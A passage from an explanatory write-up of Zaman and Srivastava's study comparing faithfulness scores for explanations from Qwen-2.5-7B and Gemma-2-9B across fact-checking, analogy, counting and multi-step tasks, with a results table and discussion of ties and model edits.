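- *Early Answering*, *Filler Tokens* and *Adding Mistakes* damage the reasoning by cutting it short, replacing it with dots or inserting errors. A larger effect on the answer counts as more faithful.
- *Paraphrasing* rewords the reasoning, and a smaller effect on the answer counts as more faithful.
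- *CC-SHAP* compares the input words that contributed to the answer with those that contributed to the explanation.
- *Simulatability* checks whether the explanation helps another model predict the answer.
- *Counterfactual Edits* inserts a random word into the input. If the answer changes, the explanation should mention the word.

The table lists five of the scores and the share of pairs each ranked correctly, first for the model Qwen-2.5-7B and then for Gemma-2-9B. CC-SHAP appears twice because it applies to both kinds of explanation.

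| Score | Fact-checking | Analogies | Counting objects | Several-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Answering | 0.752 / 0.416 | 0.501 / 0.300 | 0.468 / 0.286 | 0.490 / 0.465 |
| Filler Tokens | 0.824 / 0.280 | 0.554 / 0.551 | 0.432 / 0.266 | 0.515 / 0.470 |
| Adding Mistakes | 0.493 / 0.405 | 0.580 / 0.599 | 0.579 / 0.417 | 0.440 / 0.550 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 / 0.563 | 0.561 / 0.509 | 0.609 / 0.581 | 0.510 / 0.535 |
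| CC-SHAP, reasoning before answer | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.490 / 0.540 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation after answer | 0.554 / 0.540 | 0.345 / 0.898 | 0.551 / 0.466 | 0.475 / 0.560 |

Paraphrasing was the most reliable score, doing significantly better than chance in five of its eight tests, but no score did so on the multi-step questions. Filler Tokens ranked 82 percent of the fact-checking pairs correctly for Qwen but 28 percent for Gemma, so a score can work on one model and fail on another. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that cutting reasoning short can produce text unlike anything in the model's training data, which is the same problem that affects graphs with most of their edges removed.

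Simulatability and Counterfactual Edits ranked between 0 and 7.7 percent of pairs correctly. Both scores can give the two explanations in a pair the same value, and the test counts a tie as a failure, which can push results far below chance. Ties had a large effect on Filler Tokens, which ranked 0.8 percent of the fact-checking pairs correctly when it recorded only whether Qwen's answer changed, and 82 percent when it recorded the change in the answer's probability. Counting each tie as half a success would have made the comparison with chance fairer.

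The results also depend on whether the edits worked. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether each edited model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. The models nearly always did for fact-checking, but less than half the time for analogies. CC-SHAP's score of 0.939 comes from the analogy task, where the labels for which explanations are faithful may be wrong.

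Another advantage of fact-checking is that if the edited model says Rihanna is not a singer, the edit must have affected its answer, because an unedited model that knows who she is would say that she is one. In the counting task, the correct number is the same before and after the edit, so the answer doesn't show whether the model used the new facts. On fact-checking, only Paraphrasing and CC-SHAP ranked the true explanation above the false one in more than half the pairs for both models, and neither did so in more than 60% of pairs.
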